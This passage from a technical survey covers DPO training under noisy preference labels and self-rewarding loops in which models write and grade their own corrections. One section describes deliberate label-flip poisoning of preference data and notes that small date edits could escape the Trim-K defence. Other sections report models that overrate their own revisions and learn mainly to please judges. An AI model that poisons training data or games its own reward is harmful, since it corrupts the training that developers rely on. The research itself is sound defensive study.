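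With 80 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the rise at 20% may be due to chance. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 judged these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the 7-billion-parameter models trained without added flips, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO was 6.25 points on Vicuna but only 0.25 on AlpacaEval 2.

In one test where 20% of the pairs had flipped labels, the method gave those pairs an average flip weight of 0.47 and the others 0.20. The AUROC, the chance that a flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than an unflipped one, was 0.731, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These results measure how well the method finds wrong labels, which a higher win rate doesn't show.

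A second test, of what Cho and colleagues call hard-pair corruption, went much worse.

| Flipped labels | Pairs where flip had the largest weight | Average flip weight, flipped pairs | Average flip weight, other pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.368 |
| 20% | 44% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.592 |

With 5% and 10% of labels flipped, the method gave the flipped labels less flip weight than the untouched ones. Cho and colleagues emphasise that the total flip weight rises with the number of flips, but they warn that the weights aren't an audit of the dataset and note that some of the untouched labels were probably wrong to begin with. Still, the method can't have repaired many of the added flips if it gave them less flip weight than the other labels. If hard pairs resemble hard prompts, the flips in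 this test are more like a reviser's errors than random flips are.

Part of the problem may be that $z$ measures a pair's margin relative to the average. If the average margin is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 2 has a $z$ of −1, even though the model ranks it as labelled. With the settings from the main experiments, and if the three states start with equal weight, its flip weight would be 0.91. In a correction set, this could easily happen to a one-word edit among many complete rewrites, because a rewrite has many more tokens that can add to the margin. Changing 1859 to 1869 might then look suspicious just because the edit is small. Comparing margins only among edits of similar size would reduce this risk, though Cho and colleagues did not test it.

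Because the labels the method reverses depend on what the model has already learned, an early error could reinforce itself. Cho and colleagues checked for this in three ways. Extending the initial period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training barely changed the AUROC in the first test, from 0.731 to 0.734. The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of all correction. On 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs kept out of training, the flip weight predicted where Skywork-Reward-V2 would disagree with the label, with an AUROC of 0.779.

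The last check is the most informative, since the reward model had no part in the training. But it measures only agreement with that reward model, which may share some of the language model's errors. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the trained model and the reference model share systematic errors. This is normal in a correction set, which exists to fix the reference model's errors. A right correction that contradicts much of what the model has learned may gain margin slowly, and the method could then reverse the pair.

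### Deliberate flips

An attacker can choose which labels to flip to do the most harm. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence for this case. It rests on the fact that a pair's weights under the two possible labels, such as 0.12 and 0.88, always add up to 1. Flipping a label therefore changes the pair's gradient by

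$$\beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

whatever the margin is. Yang and colleagues mostly study log-linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a model, the expression in brackets is just the difference between the two responses' features, so a developer can calculate before training how much damage each flip could do. The size of the damage is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label.

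The Trim-K method assumes that an attacker can flip at most $K$ labels. It removes the $K$ pairs that could do the most damage, without identifying which labels were flipped. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each trained model and one trained by DPO on the correct labels, over 100 candidate responses per prompt. When the attacker flipped the pairs that would do the most damage, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the ideal case for the defence, because it removes exactly the pairs the attacker chose. Against an attack that steered the model towards a particular target, the divergence was 0.118 with Trim-K and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and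 0.130 with the penalty alone.

If $K$ is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the defence throws away good data. Trimming helps only if some pairs can do much more damage than others. Suppose that 10% of labels may be flipped and that each flip would change its pair's gradient by the same amount, $s$. Without a defence, the attack can shift the average gradient by at most 0.1$s$. Trim-K guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.31$s$, because its bound includes the error from removing good pairs.

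For corrections, the defence would remove the heaviest rewrites and keep the lightest edits. An attacker who changed only dates would probably escape it, because replacing "1859" with "1869" hardly changes a sentence's features. The analysis also covers only flipped labels on existing pairs, whereas someone who edits a chatbot's drafts can write a new false correction. Checking who made each edit and limiting how many pairs one person can contribute would address this second attack more directly.

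### Ties and pairs in which both responses are bad

Reversing the label repairs a pair only if the rejected response deserves to be chosen. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *pairwise noise*, where the ranking is wrong, from *pointwise noise*, where the responses are of low quality. It finds that DPO withstands pointwise noise fairly well, especially with a suitable beta, but is weak against pairwise noise. Withstanding bad responses doesn't mean that DPO learns the right answer from them.

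In a tie, the two responses are equally good, so the label is arbitrary. With conservative and robust DPO, the model still learns to prefer one of them if it has only that pair to learn from. GDPO ignores a tie if the soft label is close to 0.5. PLC-DPO has a loss designed for ties, and its advantage over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the pairs with responses that had equal scores.

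But PLC-DPO recognised these ties only weakly. On the added ties, the average tie weight was 0.094, compared with 0.084 on other pairs. The flip weight was 0.194, compared with 0.127, so the method treated a tie as a reversed label more than as a tie. On a separate dataset with several human votes per pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 when the voters were unanimous and 0.100 when most of them called a tie. That difference is statistically significant, but too small to tell whether an individual pair is a tie.

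Other pairs are only partly right. One correction in the earlier Mars example replaces William Herschel with the right discoverer, Asaph Hall, but introduces a wrong date. The pair teaches the wrong date if its label is kept and the wrong name if the label is reversed. Shashidhar and colleagues consider errors in parts of a response more realistic than complete flips. They train a version of DPO that scores each segment of a response to tolerate small errors in those scores. Separate scores for the two claims would at least let training reward the name without rewarding the date, though tolerating small errors wouldn't fix the date itself.

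When the correction names Percival Lowell instead, both responses are wrong, so neither label is right. Treating the pair as a tie avoids teaching either preference but leaves the model as likely as before to name Herschel. None of these losses can supply the correct name, Asaph Hall, so someone has to write a new correction.

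## Models that write and grade their own corrections

When neither response in a pair is right, the pair needs a new correction, and the cheapest way to get one is to have the model being trained write it. The model can also judge which response is better. A developer can then repeat a loop in which the model answers a set of prompts, corrects or ranks its answers, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. Each round normally uses the previous round's model as its reference model, so the margin measures change since the last round, not since the start.

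Making the pairs takes only computing time. The rejected responses come from the model itself, and when the corrected ones do too, the pairs don't introduce another writer's style. But the model's mistakes can affect both the responses and the preference labels.

### Three versions of the loop

**SPIN.** Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, took the good answers from an existing SFT dataset. Each round of their method, SPIN, has three steps:

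1. The current model, $\pi_t$, answers every prompt in the dataset.
2. The dataset's answer becomes the chosen response and the model's answer the rejected one, with no judge involved.
3. The DPO loss trains the next model, $\pi_{t+1}$, with $\pi_t$ as the reference model.

One prompt was about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The model made up exact shares, including 55% by car. The dataset's answer included a disclaimer about having no current data and named buses as the traditional choice. After one round, the model described the options without giving any percentages.

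If training reached the minimum of the loss, each round would produce

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues derived this end point for DPO with $\pi_t$ as both the reference model and the source of rejected responses. Training stops changing the model once it matches the dataset, so the dataset limits how good the model can become.

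The formula also shows that a small beta can make the loop unstable. Let $d_t$ be the model's log-odds of answering 1869 rather than 1859, minus the dataset's. Then $d_{t+1} = (1 - 1/\beta)\,d_t$. With beta at 1, one round closes the difference. With beta at 0.1, the model overshoots and ends up nine times as far away on the other side. Real training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, but Chen, Deng and colleagues suggest raising beta as the model approaches the data.

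"Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models" reports four rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, which raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about 1.0 combined. More SFT on the same data added less than a point. The paper describes the preferred answers as human, but OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues they came from, so some of the gain may be distillation from a stronger model.

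SPIN depends on the chosen responses being good. Qwen's score fell when Wang, Li and colleagues trained it with SPIN, using ChatGPT replies as the chosen responses.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained a model without outside answers. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. SFT first teaches the model to answer requests and evaluate answers. The model then writes several responses to each new prompt and scores them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair.

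The scoring prompt awards points for relevance, covering much of the question, usefulness, clear organisation, and expert quality without padding. None of the five criteria mentions accuracy, so a well-written answer that wrongly says the Suez Canal opened in 1859 could easily get full marks.

**DICE.** A model trained with DPO can score responses with its implicit reward. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this reward to label new pairs. In each round of their method, DICE, the model writes 16 responses to every prompt. Each response's score is its implicit reward, calculated from the two most recent models, minus a length penalty. The best and worst responses form a pair, and the model trains on a mixture of these pairs and some of the original preference data with DPO.

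This reward favours whatever the last round of training made more likely. If the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards, and training reached its minimum, then without the penalty and the older data the next model would simply repeat the last step:

$$\pi_{t}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)}$$

That helps if the last step went in the right direction but not far enough, though it doesn't help with a date the earlier training never favoured.

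The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one and two further rounds. Both models had already been through DPO.

| Further training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4, then 5.0 | 20.2, then 21.0 |
| Pairs scored by prompting the model | 15.4, then 14.1 | 20.3, then 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0, then 20.7 | 25.1, then 27.6 |

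These results are the best evidence for letting a model make its own pairs. Repeating DPO on the old pairs eventually ruined the Zephyr model, while training on new responses that the model had labeled itself improved it. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose beta using AlpacaEval 2, which inflates the AlpacaEval 2 score in every row, but scores on Arena-Hard also rose, from 10.2 to 18.5 for Zephyr and from 22.3 to 39.1 for Llama.

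The implicit reward also ranked the model's own responses fairly well. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, its rankings matched GPT-4o's 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data.

### When the model cannot find its mistake

The loops above only compare complete answers, but a model that rewrites its own answer has to find the fault first, usually without help. Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way, and *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, summarizes later work with similar findings. Unaided self-correction can turn right answers into wrong ones, while telling a model where its error is helps.

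Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that the effect of self-correction depends on the task. They asked five models to answer questions, then reconsider and answer again without outside feedback. Average accuracy across the models rose on every benchmark. But DPO learns from individual pairs, so a developer needs to know what share of the revisions that changed an answer's correctness turned a wrong answer into a right one. The table gives that share, calculated from their counts.

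| Model | Logical formulas | Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Expert questions, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 94% | 47% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 49% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97% | 68% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 98% | 61% | 65% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 58% | 53% |

The Gemini Pro row combines two versions, 3 Pro Preview for the first two columns and 2.5 Pro for the last. In the first column, the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Nearly every change there was an improvement. In the other two columns, a developer who always marked the revision as chosen would get between a third and a half of these labels wrong.

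A rise in accuracy can hide new errors. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5%, even though it changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. It gained only because it had many more wrong answers to change. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the changes from wrong to right were probably lucky guesses.

A model may also revise for no good reason. In the word game Codenames, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs changing, and a developer can measure the rate before building any preference pairs.

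Reasoning models have this problem too. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Gemini Pro gained less from self-correction than most models, perhaps because it already checks its work while reasoning. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), which covers small models with and without reasoning training, reports that past a certain point, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy.

The simplest remedy is to check both answers against known solutions or tests. A developer who knows the answers to the training problems is free to use them when building training data. Critics of the early self-correction research objected that some experiments used the right answers to guide revision, but their objection was that a model can't do this when a user asks a new question, which doesn't apply here.

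### A model that overrates its revisions

Without an outside check, the model has to judge for itself whether the revision is better. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how far this judgement can differ from a person's. They had models translate sentences from Yoruba, list the errors in their own translations, and revise them up to ten times. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score. A graduate student scored 50 translations per model from before and after the revisions, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to −25. The table shows how many points higher the models' own scores were than the student's.

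| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations had not measurably improved. In one source sentence, a team has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first wrote "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the student scored this −11. Two revisions later, the translation read "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The student still scored it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0. In a correction set, this pair would teach only a change of wording.

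These are old models, but the rule for accepting revisions would cause some overrating in any model, because it keeps revisions that the model happens to overrate along with those that are better. Choosing the best of many samples has the same effect. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B pick the best of its own translations, its overrating, measured against an automatic metric, rose from 8.8 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32.

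Selection can still help. Suppose true quality and the judge's error are independent, each with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring response of 16 then scores about 2.5 points above average, and half of that margin is real quality. Selection becomes a problem when the judge's errors follow a pattern, because DPO amplifies whatever the chosen responses have in common.

Models do seem to overrate text written in their own style. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had three models paraphrase another system's translations in their own style. Quality fell, but the models overrated the paraphrases more than the original translations. By a separate metric, repeated revision also made translations more fluent but not more accurate. Training on preference pairs built from such revisions would teach the model to sound more like itself. Preference leakage, where a judge favours models trained on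 its output, is a milder form of the same problem.

The result improved when a separate model with access to a reference translation gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of its errors, but not how to fix them. GPT-4's first revision then rose from −11 to −2 in the student's scoring, and its second to −1. GPT-4 could evidently translate the sentence but couldn't identify the errors in its own attempt. For corrections, this suggests having a person or a program point out the fault and letting the model write the repair, which also keeps an outside reviser's style out of the pair.

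### Errors that build up from round to round

A wrong label does more harm in a loop than in a single round of training, because the model that learns from it also labels the next set of pairs. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) ran two rounds of training on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models ranked five of their own responses to each prompt by implicit reward. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions.

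| Labels | Llama 2: start | Llama 2: two rounds | Llama 3: start | Llama 3: two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 49.4 | 40.1 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| The model's own, with CREAM | 49.4 | 50.5 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Outside reward model and known answers | 49.4 | 59.4 | 80.2 | 82.1 |

Llama 2 lost nine points when it trained on its own responses with only its own labels, but gained ten with outside labels. Its responses must therefore have included plenty worth learning from, and the difference in results came from how they were ranked.

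The rankings were also unstable. Wang, He and colleagues compared two successive Llama 3 models from the plain loop and found that the models picked the same best and the same worst response for only 3% of prompts, compared with 5% expected from random choice.

CREAM uses this disagreement as a warning. Both the current model and the previous one rank the responses, and $C$ is the share of response pairs that they put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss for a pair with margin $m$ is then

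$$C\,L(m) + (1 - C)\,L(-m)$$

where $L(m)$ is the ordinary DPO loss. This is conservative DPO with a flip rate of $1 - C$, so the less the two models agree, the sooner the loss stops widening the margin. With $C$ at 0.73, the value after the first round for Llama 3, it stops at 0.99. With $C$ at 0.92, the value after the second, it stops at 2.44.

The method has two weaknesses for corrections. First, because $C$ is a single average, the loss treats a doubtful pair the same as a clear one. Second, models can agree on a wrong label. Two successive models that both wrongly date the canal's opening to 1859 will agree perfectly, and the loss will then give their label more weight. A gentler loss also changes the model less, which alone would make successive models agree more often.

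In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) give more direct evidence that wrong labels cause the decline. They ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B with labels from an outside reward model, and flipped a fixed share of the labels at random in every round. The figures are win rates against the SFT model.

| Flipped labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
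| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With no added label flips, every round improved the model. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, the third round undid some of the progress. With 70% flipped, each round made the model worse, as expected when most labels are wrong.

The last column shows their remedy, which replaces the reference model. Instead of the latest model, they use a weighted average of the parameters of all models so far:

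$$\theta^{*} = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ are trained on preference pairs, with an extra term that spreads the weight across models. Without that term, nearly all the weight went to one model, and the win rate with 10% of labels flipped was 63.0 instead of 68.4. A plain average gave 63.7. Merging keeps one bad round from dominating the reference model, but it doesn't correct any labels, and with 70% flipped it only slowed the decline. Fu and Xue also didn't test merging on a model that labels its own pairs, where the labeling errors would be less random than these flips.

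### Answers that keep getting longer

A judge's slight preference for long answers has a small effect in one round, but the effect grows when the process repeats. The next model trains on the longer responses the judge chose, so it writes longer answers, and the judge then favours the longest of those. When Chen, Liu and colleagues labelled Zephyr's responses by implicit reward alone, the chosen response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one.

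Their length penalty subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of characters in the response. They tried different values of $\alpha$ until the average difference in length was close to zero. At $\alpha = 0.023$ it was −21 characters. Trying a new value needs no training, because it only changes which of the existing responses form the pairs.

The next table shows Zephyr after one round on its own pairs alone.

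| Penalty | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |

Before this round, the length-adjusted win rate was 12.7, so without the length penalty the model had learned little besides writing longer answers. Doubling the penalty produced short, poor answers. In a correction set, too strong a penalty would favour revisions that delete content, like the one that cut the answer about Mars to "Mars has two moons."

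### Chosen and rejected responses that grow alike

As a model improves, its worst answers improve too. Wang, Wang and colleagues tracked Llama 3.1 8B over four rounds of self-rewarding training and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the hidden representations of the two became more similar.

They argue that this eventually stops the model from learning. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two responses, then

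$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le K\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

The left side is the size of the bracketed term in the DPO gradient. If $K$ doesn't grow as the representations converge, the right side goes to zero, and so does the gradient. But $K$ depends on the pair, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the gradient vanishes.

The model in the experiment did keep improving, with its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rising in all four rounds, from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. A shrinking gap between the two responses may do more harm by causing wrong labels, since a judge makes more mistakes when the responses are nearly equal. Similarity would then matter much less for verified corrections. Correcting 1859 to 1869 leaves the two answers almost identical, but the gradient at the year still points in the right direction.

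Their remedy takes rejected responses from the past and chosen ones from the future. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores them all. Its own best response is chosen, and the worst response from either model is rejected. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model.
2. The temporary model writes seven more responses. If the current model scores one of them above the chosen response, it takes that place. DPO on the improved pairs then trains the current model.

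Two such rounds take about as much compute as four ordinary ones. They raised Llama's win rate to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for plain self-rewarding training. Four rounds using only the older rejected responses reached 29.1%, so most of the benefit came from those responses. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the improvement was much smaller, from 32.9% to 33.7%.

Wang, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using real complaints. DRIFT, which rejects the reply that annoyed the user, raised the smaller Qwen model's WildBench score. They also tried choosing the preferred responses in the same way but rejecting the model's own answer from before the complaint, which nobody had shown to be bad. With those pairs, the score fell from 48.7 to 46.2 in two rounds.

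Rejected responses can become outdated as the model improves, though. If the original model's answer was 1859 and the current model's answer is already the corrected 1869, the pair lowers the probability of a mistake that the model no longer makes. For a correction set, it is better to sample from the current model and keep only the prompts it still gets wrong.

### Why some loops improve and others degrade

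*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the purest case, in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current model. With beta at 1 and an exact solution, each round squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. A model that gives the correct date, 1869, in 60% of its answers and a wrong date, 1859, in the other 40% would give 1869 in 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If it started with 60% for 1859 instead, it would give the wrong date in 96% of its answers after three rounds.

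A loop with no outside information can make a model more consistent, which raises accuracy on questions where its most likely answer is right. This may be part of why Llama 3 held up over two rounds of training on its own labels and Llama 2 did not. Llama 3 started at 80% accuracy on those questions and Llama 2 at 49%.

A loop can do better than this when judging is easier than answering, as with the logical formulas, or when the model has learned from reliable examples how to judge. Before their loop began, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,871 evaluations in which GPT-4o's ranking matched the dataset's. Even so, the model improved mostly at writing responses that judges prefer. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 more than tripled, but its accuracy rose only from 53.0% to 55.0% on GSM8K and from 50.5% to 51.8% on TruthfulQA.

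Replacing the model's own labels helped further only when the new labels were clearly better. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried two sizes of AutoJ, an outside judge model. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as Llama's own scoring, and the 13-billion-parameter version did noticeably better.

Mixing in older, trusted pairs is a weaker safeguard. Chen, Liu and colleagues got their best results over two rounds when half of the data came from the original preference set, but in the first round the mixing raised the length-adjusted win rate only from 18.9 to 19.0. They saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds.

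A developer therefore has to decide when to stop, and the model's own scores are a poor guide. GPT-4's scores for its own translations kept rising while the translations did not improve. Accuracy on held-out questions with known answers would show when the model starts getting worse. In the Llama 2 experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points in the first round but by almost eight in the second, so checking after the first round and stopping there would have avoided most of the loss.
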